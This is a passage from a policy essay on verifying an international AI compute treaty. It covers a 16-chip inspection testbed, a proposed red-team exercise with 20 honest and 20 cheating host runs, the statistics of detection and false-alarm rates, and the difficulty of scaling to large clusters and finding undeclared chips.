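These four targets are sensible engineering goals, but none covers detection probability or false alarms, so meeting them would not show how often the system catches a cheater. An error of 10 per cent is fewer than two chips in this testbed but 10,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. The repair target is easier to meet if the red team finds little to repair.

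The first version does not include recomputation, so it will not test the central part of Cankaya's design. This version relies on attestation to identify the model, but researchers have already extracted attestation keys from servers they could physically open. Later in the 18-month project, Lucid plans to develop a recomputation system that red teams can attack.

Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000, that the system cannot check undeclared chips, and that it will measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them. It says "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, while Lucid describes the project as just starting. Neither account includes any results.

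### An exercise with honest and cheating hosts

Lucid's testbed should reveal flaws, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty would also want to know how often inspectors would catch a cheating host and how often they would accuse an honest one. Organisers could measure both rates by using sealed instructions, which would also improve warhead exercises, to have the host cheat in some runs and not in others.

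A host team would operate the data centre, an inspector team would monitor it, and a red team would work inside the host's organisation, as a cheating state's engineers would. A control team would put 20 honest and 20 cheating runs in random order and give an outside party a sealed copy of the list. The inspectors should not know how many runs are honest, or they could work out the last few by counting. The red team should come to work during the honest runs too, because its absence would reveal which runs were honest.

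In each cheating run, the red team would have a specific task, such as training a model of a certain size or using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, and would have to get the result out of the building. The forbidden material could be harmless, such as a set of recipes that the exercise bans. The control team would record whether the red team finished the task as well as whether the inspectors noticed, because a cheater that escapes detection but produces nothing has not really defeated the system.

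The honest runs should include software updates, broken drives and power cuts, since these are likely to cause false alarms under a real treaty. The host team should also protect its secrets as a real host would, because inspectors who can ask for anything will do better than they would under managed access.

The red team should have the complete design, including the software, and a replica to practise on, because a state could build a replica too. It should be able to open the servers and enter any part of the building that the treaty leaves under the host's control. The red team would still have to get past the guards and cameras that the treaty provides.

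The organisers should state the budget in advance. Ten people would work about 10,000 hours in six months, which would cost $2.5 million at $250 an hour, plus equipment. That is less effort than DARPA's hackers put into five experimental processors, and a state could spend far more. If each run lasted a week, the organisers could complete all 40 runs in ten weeks with four identical installations.

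Most of these features have already appeared in other exercises, though not together:

| Feature | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Real and false cases in an order that inspectors don't know | Field Test 34 |
| A host that negotiates access and guards its secrets | The British exercises with Norway and the United States |
| A control team that alone knows the scenario | The test ban rehearsal in Jordan |
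| Attackers who may study the whole design | The competition to choose AES |
| A test plan hidden from the builder | Lucid's testbed |
| Publication rules agreed before the test | California's review of voting machines |

### What 40 runs could establish

Suppose the inspectors catch the red team in 18 of the 20 cheating runs and raise no false alarms in the 20 honest runs. The best estimate of the detection probability is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. The false alarm rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, since at that rate 20 honest runs would produce no false alarms about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

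A false alarm rate of 14 per cent a week would mean about seven false accusations a year at one honest data centre. It would also make real alarms less convincing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the host is cheating in a given week, and the inspectors catch 90 per cent of cheating. An alarm would raise the probability of cheating to only 42 per cent with a false alarm rate of 14 per cent, compared with 91 per cent with a rate of 1 per cent.

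Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 honest runs without an alarm. The organisers could collect these outside the exercise, without a red team, by leaving the equipment running in several ordinary data centres whose owners were not cheating. They would investigate every alarm. Six data centres would provide just over 300 weeks of data in a year. Those weeks would not be fully independent, but the data would reveal the common causes of false alarms.

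Extra cheating runs are much more expensive. The total number of detections also matters less than the order of detections and misses. If the inspectors catch the first 15 of 20 attempts and miss the last five because the red team has found a method that works, they score 75 per cent, the same as if the five misses had been spread at random. But a real host would use only the successful method, so the detection probability that matters might be close to zero.

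The organisers should therefore let the red team repeat its best method. If that method escaped detection in ten runs out of ten, the inspectors' chance of catching it would probably be below 26 per cent, whatever their overall score. After repairing the weakness, the builders would need a new set of runs, because the old results would no longer describe the system. A different red team would be preferable, since the first might keep trying variations of the attack that had worked.

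### Larger clusters and missing chips

A successful exercise on 16 chips, or a few hundred, would not show whether installers could fit the same equipment correctly throughout a large data centre. If 100,000 chips work in groups of 300, the host needs about 333 sets of taps. Even if installers get each set right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that every set is right is only about 3.5 per cent.

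One bad installation would not ruin the system, because the host would have to know which group had the faulty taps and would then have only 300 chips for secret work, too few for a large model. The danger is a fault that affects many groups, such as a wiring mistake in the standard instructions or a compromised supplier. To test for this, the control team could plant installation errors in a large data centre and see how many the inspectors found. The host would not need to run any forbidden work, so the test could take place while a new data centre was being built.

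Data centres also change much faster than warheads. A host may update its software every week and replace its chips after a few years, and either change might open a new route for cheating or close an old one, so the results of an exercise would go out of date quickly. However, inspectors can recheck old computing records, while they cannot re-examine a warhead that no longer exists. Cankaya notes that a cheater would have to fool future inspection software as well as today's. To test this advantage, the organisers could keep the records from cheating runs that the inspectors missed and have another team examine them a year later with better tools.

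Undeclared chips are a harder problem, because taps and memory wipes work only on computers the inspector knows about. Better monitoring of declared data centres might encourage a determined cheater to build a hidden one. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory until their destruction, and using whistleblowers and intelligence to find any that go missing.

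Red teams could test those methods too, with a different exercise. With the cooperation of a chip maker and several cloud companies, a control team could divert a few hundred chips to an unmarked building, alter the records to hide the diversion, and ask inspectors to find them. In some trials, no chips would be missing. The companies' employees would know that a trial might be under way, so the exercise would be a poor test of whether real whistleblowers would risk coming forward. It could still show how often inspectors can use sales records, deliveries and electricity consumption to find missing chips, and how often they suspect a company that has hidden nothing.
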